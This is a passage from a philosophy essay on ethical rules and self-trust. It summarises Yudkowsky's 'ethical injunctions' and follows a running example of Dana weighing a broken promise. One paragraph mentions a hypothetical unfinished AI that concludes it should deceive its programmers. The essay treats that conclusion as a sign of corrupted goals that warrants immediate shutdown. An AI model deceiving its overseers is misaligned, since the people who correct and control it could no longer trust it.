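Yudkowsky therefore recommends the rule that nobody should cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He deliberately avoids saying "even when it *seems* to provide a benefit", because people would answer that in their case the benefit is real. He ultimately justifies such rules by their consequences, since people who know that their reasoning is biased will do better by following them.

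In *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008, he adds a second reason for having such rules. Some acts usually turn out well but occasionally lead to disaster for reasons the person never considered. He thinks self-deception is the clearest example, because someone who has hidden the truth from himself can't estimate the harm that hiding it will do. For example, a man who prays about a lump when he should see a doctor may lose more than the comfort his belief ever gave him.

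Yudkowsky argues that knowing about these dangers does not make it safe to include them in the calculation and break the rule if breaking it still looks best, because the new calculation may be as biased as the old one. He compares this to an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers. That conclusion is a sign that something has gone wrong with the AI's goals, so he would want it to shut down at once, without first working out whether it should. He also observes that people who believe they have outgrown ordinary ethics always seem to want more lenient rules. If they were only correcting honest mistakes, we would expect some of the corrections to make the rules stricter.

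A rule can also do good that doesn't show up in any single case. *Ethical Injunction*, a LessWrong page, gives the example of priests who keep confessions secret. A priest who reported a murderer might save a life, but if murderers knew that priests did this, they would stop confessing. Similarly, if Dana keeps her promises only when she still agrees with them on the day, nobody will rely on one enough to hire a van.

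### When the rule is wrong

But a rule can be mistaken too, as Huckleberry Finn's rule against helping runaway slaves was. Yudkowsky raises a difficult case for one of the rules he suggests, which is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it seems right. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink it, because it was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them but let them stay when Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he still can't bring himself to criticize what Haukelid did.

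The rules we need also depend on the mistakes we tend to make. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who *overestimate* the harm they do to others when they benefit themselves. If they followed our cautious rules, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. They need a rule that tells them to act even when acting seems to harm the tribe. So Dana can't just pick the strictest rules. She needs evidence about how people like her usually go wrong, and that evidence could also be mistaken. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether he can endorse any rule as absolute.

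It helps to review a rule when nothing depends on it. Dana could adopt the rule that she never cancels on someone late at night, however good her argument seems. She should seriously consider an exception that she thinks of on a Tuesday afternoon, but wait if it occurs to her at eleven on a Friday night with a house move the next day. This advice would have been enough for Dana, but it doesn't cover every case. Huck couldn't have waited with two armed men in front of him.

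### Has the self-trust only moved?

Dana chose all these methods herself. She decided that rested judgement beats tired judgement, that her brother is worth listening to and that she shouldn't cancel late at night. If her judgement is poor enough, she will have chosen badly, and no method she uses is guaranteed to reveal this. So she has indeed moved some of her self-trust from her verdicts to her choice of methods.

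But she has also changed what she trusts. On Friday night she trusted whatever she concluded, and now she trusts a few methods that she can describe. None of them includes the claim that she chose them well. She relies on her judgement when she chooses a method, as everyone must, but she never uses "my judgement is sound" as a reason. Proofs in PA likewise use its axioms without a premise that the axioms are sound. If she begins to doubt a method, she can examine it using the others, as Neurath's sailors replace one plank while standing on the rest.

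The remedy also won't make a bad person good. Caligula could give his victims' pain as his reason for torturing them, and he could trust his rested judgement over his tired judgement about how best to do it.

Someone like Dana is more likely to go wrong by choosing methods because of the answers they give. If she had rung the one friend who always takes her side, she would have been choosing an adviser to confirm what she had already decided. She can partly prevent this by deciding whom to ask before she has a particular question. She also has to keep listening to her brother after he tells her something unwelcome, which is harder because it is easy to find fault with an adviser who has just told you to go and carry boxes.
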